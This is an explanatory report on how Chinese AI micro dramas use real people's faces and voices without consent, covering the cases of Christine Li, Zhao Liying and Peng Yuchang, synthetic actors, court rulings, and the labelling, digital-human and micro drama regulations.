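In June Li noticed faces similar to hers in advertisements for AI dramas on several platforms. She told CCTV that the proportions and even the mole closely matched hers, but that on careful inspection the faces were not quite her own. In November she shared viewers' claims that a villain in the popular AI drama *Ugly Fox* (*丑狐*) had a blended version of her face. A former AI product manager who uses the name 夜梦人 made the drama alone, basing it on a classic Chinese ghost story. Li has not sued over the drama.

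She suspects that the makers of *The Peach Blossom Hairpin* trained an AI model on her whole set of portraits, so that a prompt such as "model with a mole on her face" now produces her likeness. She says comic or villainous characters in AI dramas are generally 80 percent similar to her.

Her explanation is possible but unproven. A photograph that a studio supplies as a reference guides the video being generated but does not by itself change the model. Li's face would appear in other companies' dramas only if a developer had trained a widely used model on her pictures, or if other creators had copied her or the character. Some of the resemblance could also arise because generators tend to give villains similar faces. The 80 percent figure is her impression, not a measurement.

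Li's lawyer, Zhao Yijie, says Li wants her features removed from the databases. Lawyers disagree about how much the law can help. Xiao Sa, a partner at the law firm Dacheng, told Beijing Evening News that people can use their right to deletion against an AI company and report illegal training to the authorities. But Fu Jian, a lawyer in Henan province, told Xiaoxiang Morning Post that it is hard to make a platform search and clean its whole database. He said courts generally deal with dramas already in circulation, not ones that someone might make later.

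Both can be right, because Li does not seem to know which companies hold her data. Zhao Yijie said she and Li cannot sue every company that generates AI images, or demand to inspect their databases on privacy grounds. Each new lawsuit would take about a year.

### Why ordinary people rarely win much

Li's followers spotted her in the drama, but someone without an audience might never learn that a drama had used their face. Wu Xingjian, a lawyer in Hubei province, says victims often find out only after a drama has spread widely. Baicai thinks there are "probably plenty of cases with unknown victims".

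People who notice a resemblance may not know where the studio got the picture. Two members of the public told Beijing Evening News that characters in AI dramas looked like them. Both remembered uploading photographs to AI apps that retouch pictures or change people's clothes, but neither knew whether the apps were the source. The studio has the prompts and reference images that could settle the question, while the victim usually has only the finished video and their own photographs. Zhao Zhanling, a partner at the Beijing law firm Javy, says that producers often call any resemblance a coincidence. He advises people to record the drama immediately, preferably with a blockchain service that can show when they made the recording.

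It can also be unclear whom to sue. In April, Li and Baicai knew of two companies that might have made *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*. One was linked to a verified Douyin account that had also published the series, and the other was listed as its producer in an official filing system. They needed more information from Hongguo to know which was responsible. Zhao Yijie said producers can hide behind temporary companies, and that some allegedly use servers abroad. Wu recommends suing the producer and the platform together, which also pressures the platform to remove the drama quickly.

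Li may lose money even if she wins in court. Lawyers told AFP that she could not expect much compensation, because an ordinary person's likeness has limited commercial value. If a court based the award on the usual licence fee of 500 to 1,500 yuan, notary and legal fees could easily exceed it. Lost work may be worth far more, but to prove it Li would probably need a client to confirm that it turned her down because of the drama.

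People who complain can be sued for it. In August 华龙网 reported that an actress in Beijing had told a platform that the lead in an AI drama closely matched her portraits. The producer denied it and took her to court. For most people, a complaint to the platform is still the fastest and cheapest option, but it usually gets the drama removed without bringing them compensation.

### Did studios start buying faces instead?

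Studios were already buying faces when the scandal broke. The broker Liubai and Li Xin's company in Hangzhou both started in March. The scandal may have encouraged this, but neither gave it as a reason.

Several studio editors told Beijing Evening News that taking a face is free and good enough if all they want is an attractive character. But they said studios prefer licensed faces because they reduce legal risk, give studios exclusive characters and make expressions look more natural. These editors have an interest in sounding law-abiding, and a studio that still takes faces is unlikely to tell a reporter. Lin Xi, who runs another studio, said the quickest way to keep a character consistent is to take pictures of a real actor, influencer or ordinary person from several angles.

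Ziming says he began licensing ordinary people's faces after repeated warnings that his characters looked like celebrities. Correcting those shots wasted computing power and staff time, and he found it cheaper overall to pay for faces. Some small teams avoid the fee by photographing themselves.

Asked whether a generated character might infringe an ordinary person's rights, Ziming said he was not currently worried about this. He mentioned the scandal over *The Peach Blossom Hairpin* and said the consequences for its makers were bearable.

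His figures help explain why. A fairly good AI serial costs him 30,000 to 50,000 yuan, and a licence costs up to about 1,000 yuan per person, so licensing five leads could cost 5,000 yuan. If a studio would lose 50,000 yuan when a platform removed its serial, licensing would save money only if using the faces without permission carried more than a one-in-ten chance of removal. A celebrity's fans and lawyers may well push the risk above that. The risk could be much lower for an unknown person's face, so studios would have a strong financial reason to pay only if platforms demanded proof of permission before release.

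## Celebrity lookalikes and synthetic actors

On 10 November 2026 a Beijing court heard a lawsuit by Zhao Liying (赵丽颖), one of China's most famous actresses, over dramas on Hongguo that allegedly used her face. Zhao's fame should make it much easier for her than for Christine Li, a little-known model, to convince a court that viewers could recognise her in an AI character.

### Zhao Liying's lawsuit

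The firmest facts about Zhao Liying's lawsuit come from a hearing notice on the business database Qichacha. *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse as experts urge stronger* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhao is suing Beijing Bimo Liuxiang Technology, which is associated with Hongguo; the company's sole owner, Beijing Douyin Information Service; and a person surnamed Shi. Red Star News reports that the notice describes the case as a portrait right dispute. The Mentougou District People's Court held the hearing online.

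Zhao's side reportedly says that some dramas on Hongguo used face swapping and face blending to give characters her features, and that some put her picture on their covers to attract viewers. The news site ifeng notes that no public court document confirms these details. Reports also don't name the dramas or explain what Shi is supposed to have done. The covers may be the easier part of the case, because if one shows an actual photograph of Zhao, she doesn't have to prove anything about AI.

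三立娛樂星聞's *有夠狂！趙麗穎連抖音母公司也一起告 求償400萬、4.3萬部短劇慘遭清洗* (2026) reports that Zhao Liying wants a public apology and 810,000 yuan for her losses and legal costs, but gives no source for the figure. If the figure is right, she is asking for less than Joey Wong's seven-figure licence fee. The sum would still be at least ten times what Jiangyou Culture spends on a serial, so it could ruin a small producer.

The court had not ruled by 2 December, according to a post on ifeng. Hongguo had made no verifiable statement about the suit by 12 November. On 17 November it published figures on its clean-up of likeness violations. The figures cover April to October, so the work they count came before the hearing, although 三立娛樂星聞 presents the clean-up as an urgent response to Zhao.

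### Other performers' complaints

Zhao is unusual mainly because she went to court. In April the studios of the actors Yi Yangqianxi (Jackson Yee) and Deng Wei complained about AI dramas, and Li lists similar disputes involving Yang Zi, Xiao Zhan and Cheng Yi. Yu Shuxin's studio followed in July, Song Weilong's in August and Liu Haocun's on 1 December. According to IT时报, Hongguo's customer service told people who asked about such disputes that AI dramas were a new genre and the platform's review process might be imperfect.

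In the later statements, each studio says it never authorised the use of the performer's face or voice, demands that the content be removed, and threatens to sue anyone who refuses. Yu's and Liu's studios also said they had preserved evidence. But press accounts of the statements mention "some" dramas or videos without naming them, so outsiders cannot check how close the resemblance is.

### When a face or voice counts as someone's own

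Article 1018 of the Civil Code defines a portrait as an external image, in any medium, by which people can identify a specific natural person. Article 1019 bars others from making, using or publishing someone's portrait without consent, unless the law provides otherwise. It also specifically prohibits using information technology to forge a person's likeness. Article 1023 extends the portrait rules to voices, where they can be applied.

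A generated face therefore doesn't have to match a photograph exactly. Lin Feiran, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Jingdu, told China Youth Daily that courts consider whether the general public, or a particular group, would connect the face with a specific person. Courts compare the face's outline and features. Judges can decide obvious cases themselves and send disputed ones to forensic experts.

Viewers' comments can also help, according to the lawyer Li Yunkai. A court should treat them with some care, though, because anyone who has just read about Zhao's lawsuit is likely to see her in the character. Comments posted before the publicity are better evidence. Her lawyers could also show the character to people without naming anyone and count how many think of her.

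The audience that recognises a face can be very small. *Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI-related Cases* (Davidson and Ng, 2026) describes a person surnamed Sun who used AI to turn another chat-group member's profile photograph into an anime-style picture with revealing clothes, then posted it in the group. The court found that others in the group could still identify the person pictured. This should encourage Christine Li, whose own followers recognised her.

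According to Beijing News, viewers said the characters in *梦回红楼*, an AI video based on the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, closely resembled 17 actors from the 1987 television version. Many viewers already associate those roles with the 1987 cast, so costume and story probably make them quicker to see a likeness. A court would need to decide how much of the recognition comes from the face rather than from costume and story.

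The best-known voice case ended in 2024, when the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice artist surnamed Yin. She had recorded audiobooks for a company, which passed the recordings to a software developer. The developer used them to make an AI voice that apps could offer to their users. The court held that copyright in the recordings did not include permission to clone her voice. In a later case that LexBlog summarises, a company combined a parenting expert's image with a synthetic copy of the expert's voice to sell books, and the court found it had infringed both image and voice rights.

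On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion telling lower courts how to handle AI disputes. It confirms that people can object to an unauthorised digital double or synthetic voice if others can identify them from it. Making the double behave badly or say false things can also damage the person's reputation, which is a separate legal wrong.

### When producers blame coincidence

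*Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) describes a case that the court made public on 23 March. An actress found her likeness on a character in a 90-minute drama, and some viewers thought she had acted in it. The producer said the resemblance was a coincidence.

The production company said it had used only prompts such as "pretty journalist" and that the resemblance was "statistically probable". But at trial, according to Cao, it and the streaming company could not show how they had made the character, citing technical and account problems. The court ordered both to apologise and compensate the actress, but the amount does not appear in published accounts.

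The outcome is less clear for a producer who could prove that a resemblance was a coincidence. Zhao Qi, the judge in that case, said a face infringes if the public can recognise the person and nobody gave permission. Taken literally, this would cover an honest accident. But the Supreme People's Court's opinion concerns someone who uses AI to process a particular person's likeness, and it generally makes liability depend on fault. A producer with good records might therefore avoid paying for the period before anyone complained. Continuing to show the face after a complaint would be much harder to defend.

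Few disputes reach a judgment. The Guangzhou Internet Court, one of three Chinese courts specialising in online disputes, has recorded about 700 AI-related cases in three years, or roughly 19 a month. Many of these cases probably don't involve faces. Hongguo dealt with about 6,300 works a month over suspected likeness violations. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that platforms handle far more possible violations than courts do.

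### When the platform is liable too

The streaming company in the actress's case argued that it had bought valid distribution rights and had not created the drama. The court held it liable anyway because it had failed to review the content properly. Zhao Qi said platforms cannot use the volume of uploads as an excuse, since better technology raises the standard of care courts expect of them.

Hongguo can try to rely on the "notice and removal" rule in Article 1195 of the Civil Code. The rule usually protects a network service from liability for what its users upload if it acts promptly after a victim notifies it. Lin Feiran doubts that Hongguo qualifies, because it reviews dramas and puts them online itself. Its guaranteed payments to producers also make it look more like a buyer than a neutral host.

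Lin thinks Douyin's position is different because it mainly stores videos that users upload. Douyin could still be liable if a fake was so widely seen that the company should have known about it, or if its recommendation algorithm spread the video further. Owning Hongguo's operator probably isn't enough by itself to make Beijing Douyin liable, so Zhao will need to show what the parent company did.

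IT时报 describes a dispute over how much checking is reasonable. One argument is that comparing every frame of every upload with real people's faces would cost too much. The counterargument is that Hongguo can find violations on a large scale, since it took down thousands of works within weeks in April, and that it earns money from the traffic until it removes them.

Checking each leading character once would take far less work than checking every frame. If each title has six leads, the 122,000 AI micro dramas of the first quarter had about 730,000 leading characters, or roughly 8,000 a day across the industry. Software could easily compare that many faces with a list of a few thousand celebrities. This would help Zhao but not Christine Li, whose face would not be on the list. Only requiring proof of permission for every lead would protect both.

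The Supreme People's Court is more lenient with companies that provide AI generators. A provider is liable for infringing content its generator produces if the victim sends notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity and the provider fails to act promptly. Beijing News quotes the court's explanation that providers cannot foresee everything users will type. That reasoning applies to ByteDance's video app Jimeng, which generates clips on request, but it is much less persuasive for Hongguo, which receives a finished serial and can watch it before release.

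Victims can also ask for an injunction before the case is over. If they have evidence that waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair, the court can order users, platforms or AI providers to act, Xinhua reports. An early injunction could matter more than compensation if a serial attracts most of its audience in its first weeks. But the court's example was a fake sexual rumour, and a judge may see less urgency when a lookalike plays an inoffensive role.

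Even a clear ruling against Hongguo would not affect some producers. Feng Anrong, who heads an AI production team, told Jiang that many cheap productions work like advertisements in a social media feed. Their makers pay for traffic and do not depend on a drama platform's revenue share, so these productions may never go through a platform's review.

### Peng Yuchang and the problem of tracing a blend

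On 21 November viewers noticed that a character in an AI short about jobs such as nursing, accounting and law, an intern who calls himself the "scapegoat", looked and sounded like the actor Peng Yuchang. That evening Peng's studio said that many online clips had blended or swapped his face without permission, according to the news site Guancha. The studio asked platforms to search for the material, block it and help trace its source, and its lawyers began having the evidence notarised.

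No original photograph matches a blended face, and Beijing News argues that this makes tools that search for one almost useless.

Even an exact measurement of a blended face may not identify the people whose faces were used to make it. Suppose an encoder represents a blended face as the numbers 0.62, 0.38 and 0.50. The table shows two pairs of people whose faces could be blended to produce those numbers.

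| Faces used | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.20, 0.50) and (0.20, 0.80, 0.50) | 70 and 30 percent | (0.62, 0.38, 0.50) |
| (0.70, 0.30, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 60 and 40 percent | (0.62, 0.38, 0.50) |

With a real encoder, far fewer combinations of people would fit. But an investigator does not know how many faces the creator mixed or in what proportions, and the generator changes the face again when it renders the picture. The creator may also have used no photographs and instead described the features in a text prompt.

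A strong resemblance is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. If the AI micro dramas that China released from January to August had 25 characters each, they had nearly ten million characters in total. If each character had a one-in-a-million chance of closely resembling Peng, about ten would do so by accident.

The matching voice makes an accident less likely, though perhaps less so than one might expect. Before ByteDance restricted Seedance 2.0, the model generated a voice much like a tester's own after he uploaded only a picture. A creator who blended in Peng's photograph might therefore have got something like Peng's voice without using a recording.

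The best evidence is in the creator's project files, which should contain any reference photographs, the weight given to each face, the prompts, the model version and the random seed (a number that fixes the starting noise). An independent expert could enter the same settings and see whether the same face appears. If the creator had deleted the files, upload records from the AI service would help. Small accidental details, such as the mole on Christine Li's face, can also point to a particular photograph.

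Victims rarely have access to any of this. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinion, if a party holds documents or data and refuses without good reason to produce them, a court may accept the other side's claim about what they contain. In copyright cases, AI developers who deny infringement must also provide evidence of their training data and how they trained the model. Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, told Beijing Youth Daily that outsiders cannot obtain such evidence themselves. Outsiders also cannot obtain evidence of how developers used a person's face, but the copyright rule does not expressly cover faces.

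Peng may not need to trace the sources, since his portrait right depends on whether people recognise him. Proof that someone used his photographs would mainly help him rebut a claim that the resemblance is a coincidence. Such proof matters much more to someone whose face is only a small part of the blend, because nobody is likely to recognise them.

Such a person may still have a claim over their facial data. The Beijing Internet Court considered a similar problem in the case of Liao, a blogger who made videos in traditional Chinese styles. A company turned her videos into templates in which users could replace her face with their own. The court held that the company had not infringed her portrait right, because her face no longer appeared, but that it had processed her personal information without consent.

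Peng's statement could also affect whether developers may train models on his pictures. The Supreme People's Court's opinion generally allows them to train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person clearly refuses. Peng's studio has now publicly refused, but this probably has little effect on models trained before November, and anyone trying to enforce the refusal would again have to find out what was in the training data.

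### Youhug's synthetic actors

A studio can avoid asking anyone's permission by inventing a performer. On 18 March 2026, the Shanghai production company Youhug Media (also known as YaoKe Media) introduced the synthetic actors Qin Lingyue and Lin Xiyan. City News Service's *Actors Body Hits Out At Rampant AI Cloning of Voice, Image* reports that the company had "signed" the pair to star in AI television dramas.

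Viewers soon compared YaoKe Media's AI artists to the actors Zhai Zilu, Liang Jie and Zhao Jinmai, according to *YaoKe Media Introduces AI Artists Said to Resemble Zhai Zilu, Liang Jie* (Ario, 2026). Youhug said it had not used any individual's features.

Youhug and the viewers could both be right. A company that mixed many faces could say it had not used any one person's face, and a company that used only text prompts would still depend on a model trained on real faces. A template face may also resemble several popular young actors at once.

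Viewers have named different actors, which makes a legal claim harder. If a third of viewers think of one actor, a third of another and the rest of nobody, neither actor can easily show that the public recognises them. An actor would have a stronger claim if most viewers independently gave the same name. Youhug's production records could show whether its staff had used reference photographs, but not every face in the underlying model's training data.

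### Could synthetic actors replace licensed faces?

The AI star of the micro drama *The Girl Who Was Laid Off* gained more than 500,000 followers, compared with 464,000 for an influencer who was offering to license their face for 500 yuan through Huimeng Xingxiang. Studios that license influencers partly to reach their audiences can now use synthetic actors they control instead.

However, this is one hit among hundreds of thousands of titles, and followers may not pay for anything or watch the next drama. They may also have liked the story of a woman losing her job more than the face. A better test would be whether the character can attract viewers to a second, unrelated serial.

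A studio that replaces a licensed face with an invented one gains more from control than from saving the fee. There is no licensor to refuse a sequel, end the contract or get into a scandal, and the studio can put the same character in ten dramas at once. It saves very little money, because licensing an unknown face for one drama costs 500 to 1,500 yuan.

But the studio has only limited rights over that character. Article 1018 protects only natural persons, so Qin and Lin have no portrait right. If another company copied them, Youhug would have to rely on another legal basis, such as copyright. The Beijing Internet Court has protected a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion because the user's choice of prompts and settings showed enough creative effort. The Supreme People's Court, however, deliberately left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright, because opinions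 differed too widely.

Copyright also protects particular pictures better than a general look. A rival could generate a slightly different woman with much the same appeal, and Youhug would struggle to stop it. A person who licenses their face has a portrait right and can sue over a recognisable copy. A famous synthetic actor might therefore be easier to imitate than a human star.

A studio that licenses a face can also answer a complaint about a resemblance simply by naming the person whose face it used and producing the contract. This doesn't settle the matter if that person looks like a celebrity, but it makes copying a less likely explanation. Careful records of how the studio generated a synthetic face could serve the same purpose without a licensing fee, if platforms and courts accept them.

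Synthetic actors will probably meet most of the demand for anonymous faces, especially for extras. CCTV has already found that better image generators reduce the need for real faces. Hongguo's campaign against template faces supports demand for real faces for now, but better tools could also supply more varied faces. Retired stars such as Wong are safe from this competition because studios are paying for a face that audiences already love.

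Working actors such as Dai Zongqi are more at risk of being replaced. Few viewers would choose a drama because her face was in it, so a studio loses little by inventing a heroine instead, and it keeps any following the heroine attracts.

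## The rules China has set for digital humans and AI micro dramas

China has two sets of binding rules that affect licensed faces in AI micro dramas, and a third that was still a draft when last reported. Regulators can require checks on every serial before viewers see it, while courts usually act only after someone has found their face in a drama and sued. The table compares the three sets of rules.

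| Rules | Status | Whom they bind | Likeness and voice | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labelling measures | In force since 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms, app stores and people who post AI content | No consent requirement | Those in other laws |
| Digital-human measures | Draft of 3 April 2026 | Technology suppliers, service providers, users and platforms | Consent needed to model a real person | Not yet settled |
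| Micro drama measures | In force since 1 September 2026 | Producers, promoters and platforms | Not mentioned, but content may not harm others' lawful rights | Orders to correct, suspended updates and, in serious cases, penalties under older broadcasting regulations |

### Labels on AI-generated content

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services, issued the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with the NRTA and two ministries. The measures require both a visible and a hidden label. The Chinese text defines a visible label as words, sound or graphics that users can clearly notice, and a hidden label as information in the file that users can't easily see.

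In a video, the visible label must appear on the opening frame and around the player, CCTV reported. Labels in the middle and at the end are optional. The hidden label records that AI made the content, which service generated it, and its content number.

An AI generation service may supply clips without visible labels if its user agreement makes the studio responsible for labelling. This suits a studio that cuts hundreds of clips together and will not want a label on each one. The service must then keep records for at least six months of who received the clips. The studio must declare the AI content when it publishes the drama, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or hide a label.

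In May 2026 the CAC extended this approach to short videos. According to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026), platforms must make uploaders choose a label from a compulsory list before a video goes online. The list covers fictional and AI-generated material, so the order should also apply to many drama clips that people post separately.

Viewers can learn from these labels that AI made the picture, but not whose face it shows or whether that person agreed. The labels could still help someone like Peng Yuchang trace a clip, because the hidden label identifies the service that generated it, and the service's records may identify the customer. But he would have to act before the service deletes those records, and copying or re-editing a video can remove the hidden label.

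### The draft rules on digital humans

The CAC published its draft measures on digital humans on 3 April 2026, the day Hongguo announced it had removed *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) describes digital humans as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* says the rules would cover organisations and individuals that use digital humans to provide online services to the public in China.

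The draft would ban building a digital human from a specific person's likeness or voice without that person's consent, according to Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, writing in Yicai. It divides responsibility among technology suppliers, service providers, users and the platforms that distribute the content. Between providers and users, whoever actually controls the digital human would bear final responsibility. The draft would also require separate consent for data processing, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* reports that it would require security assessments and algorithm filings as well.

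The consultation closed on 6 May. On 5 August, Chen Bing was still urging the CAC to bring the measures into force soon and to set out the penalties in more detail. There is no sign of a final version since, so studios and platforms should treat the measures as a guide to what the CAC wants, not as law.

It is also unclear how far the final rules would cover micro dramas. A character with a face, a voice and a personality seems to fit the definition, even though viewers cannot talk to it. Huang Chunlin, a lawyer who analysed the draft for retailers, includes non-interactive figures among the main types of digital human. But a studio could argue that it publishes a drama and doesn't provide a service "through" its characters. Actors could not rely on the rules unless the final text resolved this.

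Separate CAC rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July, and some coverage may confuse them with this draft. According to Economic Information Daily, those rules cover chatbots and companions that maintain an emotional relationship with a user. Watching a serial involves no such relationship, so the rules add little protection for someone whose face appears in one.

### Who reviews a low-budget AI serial

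The NRTA moved much faster than the CAC. It published its draft on 24 June, took comments until 23 July and approved the final measures on 27 July. They took effect on 1 September. CCTV explains that the measures are the first departmental regulation specifically on micro dramas and have more legal force than the earlier guidance, though Xinhua's English report calls them a "policy document".

The NRTA published the full text in *9月1日起，《微短剧发展管理办法》正式施行* (2026). It divides micro dramas into three classes:

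| Class | Which serials | Who approves them before release |
|---|---|---|
| One | Large budgets, or sensitive subjects such as politics, the military, religion and policing | The NRTA or a provincial regulator, which issues a distribution licence |
| Two | Medium budgets and ordinary subjects | Usually a provincial regulator, which issues an approval document |
| Three | Low budgets and ordinary subjects | The platform, which gives the serial a programme number |

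The measures leave the NRTA to set the budget limits separately. Under rules that took effect in June 2024, platforms reviewed serials costing less than 300,000 yuan, provinces those costing between 300,000 and 1 million, and the NRTA the rest, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025). If the new limits are similar, a typical AI serial costing 100,000 to 200,000 yuan is in class three, and the platform that wants to show it, often Hongguo, decides whether it may go online.

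As an exception, a serial on a sensitive subject falls in class one however little it costs. A new AI drama about wartime agents, like the one using Liang Boluo's young face, would therefore probably need a licence.

Two scholars defended this division in 法治日报's *《微短剧发展管理办法》施行划出11条内容红线 推动行业从“拼数量”转向“拼质量”* (2026). Yang Ji, of the Communication University of Zhejiang, said it leaves ordinary subjects to the market and the platforms, so that officials can concentrate on sensitive or influential works. Zhang Zizhong, of Zhejiang University, thinks a single standard could stifle small, experimental productions. These are good reasons for regulators not to review every drama, but the division lets a company that earns advertising money from a serial judge whether it breaks the rules.

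For class three, the platform must review the serial before release and report its details and programme number to the regulator through an online system. If several platforms show the same serial, each must review its own version and issue its own number. For very short, non-professional videos that resemble micro dramas, platforms only have to monitor the content and deal with problems, so an amateur clip with a celebrity's blended face may go online without prior review.

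Article 34 requires a prominent AI label on every episode. One article covers intellectual property, but none mentions likeness or voice. The closest is Article 25, which bans content that insults or defames people, reveals their private lives or harms their lawful rights. An unauthorised double should count as harm to lawful rights, and a platform that finds such a violation must immediately stop showing the drama. The measures also require regulators to accept and handle public reports, so a person in Christine Li's position can complain to a regulator as well as to Hongguo, without the cost of a lawsuit.

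If a serial shows banned content, the regulator first orders a correction and can also suspend new episodes. The measures set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about the cost of a whole AI serial, for departing from a registered plan or an approved version, or for taking a pending serial to another regulator. The fine mainly concerns classes one and two, because class-three serials go through neither registration nor approval.

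TechNode describes a new unified label, the "Taihua" mark, for a special category of micro dramas. It appears for three seconds at the start of each episode and then stays in the upper-right corner. The first batch consisted of 11 licensed productions, so the label probably marks class-one serials. It shows that a serial has official approval, but it has little to do with AI and doesn't show whether real people agreed to appear in the serial.

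### The work behind full human review

*China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the NRTA has since called on platforms to conduct full human review of all content before release. The September measures require review before release but do not specify that people must do it, so a platform could previously have argued that automated screening was enough.

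The 430,000 releases from January to August work out to about 1,770 a day. If every title were a two-hour serial of 60 two-minute episodes, reviewers would have to watch 3,540 hours of drama each day. At six hours of viewing per shift, that would take 590 people on duty each day, or about 830 employees working five days a week. If the average serial had only 40 one-minute episodes, about 280 employees could do it. Titles that appear on several platforms would raise the total.

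The daily figure is uncertain. 法治日报 cites the China Netcasting Services Association for 367,000 new titles in the first half of the year, or about 2,030 a day, of which just over 1,500 were AI dramas. Subtracting that half-year count from the NRTA's eight-month total leaves only 63,000 titles for July and August, or about 1,000 a day. Releases may have slowed, but the two bodies also seem to count differently. The association's AI share of about 74 percent implies some 95,000 non-AI titles in six months, while the NRTA's share of over 90 percent implies fewer than 43,000 in eight.

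Companies of ByteDance's size can manage even the larger number. If a reviewer costs 10,000 yuan a month to employ, 830 reviewers would add about 150 yuan to the cost of each serial. That is tiny next to Hongguo's guarantee of around 100,000 yuan, so the expense is no reason to skip the review.

However, a reviewer cannot tell from watching a serial whether an unknown person agreed to appear in it. To find out, the platform would also have to check a licence or generation records for each lead. If a serial has six leads and each check takes five minutes, this would add half an hour per serial. The industry would need about 200 more employees for these checks, far fewer than it would need to watch the serials if each lasts two hours.

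The NRTA has not clearly required platforms to check licences for actors' likenesses and voices before releasing a serial. In September, the official Wang Xiaoliang said efforts were under way to make platforms follow the rules on authorising both, Xinhua reported. In November, the regulator promised to crack down on unauthorised use. Neither report explains what evidence a platform must collect. Until the NRTA specifies this, a platform can review a whole serial and release it without seeing any licences.

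### Support for live-action and for AI

Wang also called live-action dramas "the mainstay of quality productions" at the September news conference. He said the NRTA would guide platforms to create dedicated sections for them and provide money to help them find an audience and earn a return, but he gave no amount. The regulator does not oppose AI. In November an NRTA official described it as a tool and said that people must stay at the centre of creative work, because AI can generate images but not lived experience.

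Shanghai announced support specifically for AI micro dramas four months before Wang's statement. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (2026) describes help with renting computing power, using outside AI models and buying training data. The official text offers up to 10 million yuan for an AI agent developed for the industry, capped at 20 percent of its research costs. An outstanding micro drama can receive up to 3 million yuan, or 4.5 million if it also promotes the city. Shanghai also wants to develop communities of one-person AI companies, which would have little need for actors.

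Other cities are doing something similar. Shenzhen includes AI-generated and ultra-high-definition serials as one of four categories in its *2026年深圳市推动数字创意产业高质量发展项目微短剧创作生产扶持计划申报指南* (2026).

The national and Shanghai policies are legally compatible. The NRTA's measures encourage new technology, and the agency chose Liang's AI serial for its quality programme. Shanghai's 3 million yuan award is also open to filmed dramas. Both governments want fewer formulaic serials and more good ones.

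Their spending could still lead producers to different choices. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of an AI serial but barely changes the cost of one filmed in Hengdian. A producer choosing between the two may care more about that saving than about a statement that live-action is the mainstay.

The review system also gives AI an advantage that the NRTA may not have intended. Under the old budget limits, a filmed serial costing 500,000 yuan needs provincial approval, while an AI version costing 200,000 goes straight to the platform. Shanghai's policy may help live-action serials, because it promises to review plans for "ordinary" micro dramas within two working days and finished serials within five. Under the 2024 rules, "ordinary" meant the middle budget range, where many filmed serials fall.

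The NRTA could use stronger tools. Article 30 lets it regulate the proportion, timing and prominence of the micro dramas that platforms show. Article 31 encourages platforms to prioritise officially approved serials, which should favour bigger budgets and therefore filming. Actors would probably gain more from a firm quota or a well-funded programme than from a separate section in an app, because a section does not guarantee viewers.

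### Can a licensed face be reused forever?

The media researcher Joanne Kuai argues in an article for the Lowy Institute that a face licensed for one AI advertisement can be reused indefinitely, and that the law has not caught up. Facial recognition is used to identify people, she writes, while generative AI raises the question of what their face can do. A company may pay a small, one-off fee and keep earning from a face, while the person bears any damage to their reputation.

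If the licence covers only one advertisement, the Civil Code already requires the person's consent for any others, so the problem lies more in detecting unauthorised use than in a gap in the law. Kuai's criticism is much stronger when the licence is broad.

Suppose a woman accepts 500 yuan for a lifetime licence that lets a studio use her face in any AI drama. The studio puts her face in a hundred serials, labels every episode and shows the licence to the platform. It has complied with the labelling measures, and the platform has no obvious reason to reject the serials if their content is acceptable. The CAC's draft might not help her either, because it requires consent to build the character, and the studio would say she gave that when she signed.

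Article 25 bans some content even if her licence allows it, including obscenity and the promotion of gambling or drug use. But the studio could still cast her as a murderer, an unfaithful wife or an old woman. The micro drama measures do not require it to tell her about a new role or pay her again. They require credits for writers, directors and other personnel, but do not specify whether that includes someone who supplied only a face.

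Kuai also wants licensed faces to be traceable. Under the current rules, the hidden label identifies the AI service and the programme number identifies the serial and its platform, but neither identifies the woman or her licence, so she cannot look up where her face has appeared. She may be able to end the licence under the Civil Code or withdraw consent to the use of her facial data, but she needs to know who holds the licence or the data to do so.

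Even a right to a share of the revenue may be hard to enforce. The Chambers and Partners guide notes that platforms treat viewing data and income formulas as commercially sensitive, so their partners have difficulty checking the figures. Someone who licensed their face to one of those partners is a step further from the figures.

Chinese actors also have no union that can negotiate minimum terms for all of them. According to the guide, court rulings, statements by industry bodies and better individual contracts are filling part of this gap. It cites the agency Yuxiao Media, which offers its "AI actors" a base fee and a share of revenue. Such deals don't help anyone who has already signed a 500-yuan licence. In November, Zhang Peng of Nanjing Normal University was still calling for clearer rules on the scope and length of licences and on revenue sharing.

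Platforms could fix part of the problem without waiting for a new law. They already have to report each class-three serial and its programme number before release. If they also required every person whose licensed face is used for a lead to confirm each serial and role, the woman would learn about each new use in time to object. The studio might still be entitled to go ahead under a broad licence, but she would know which serial to watch and whom to contact.
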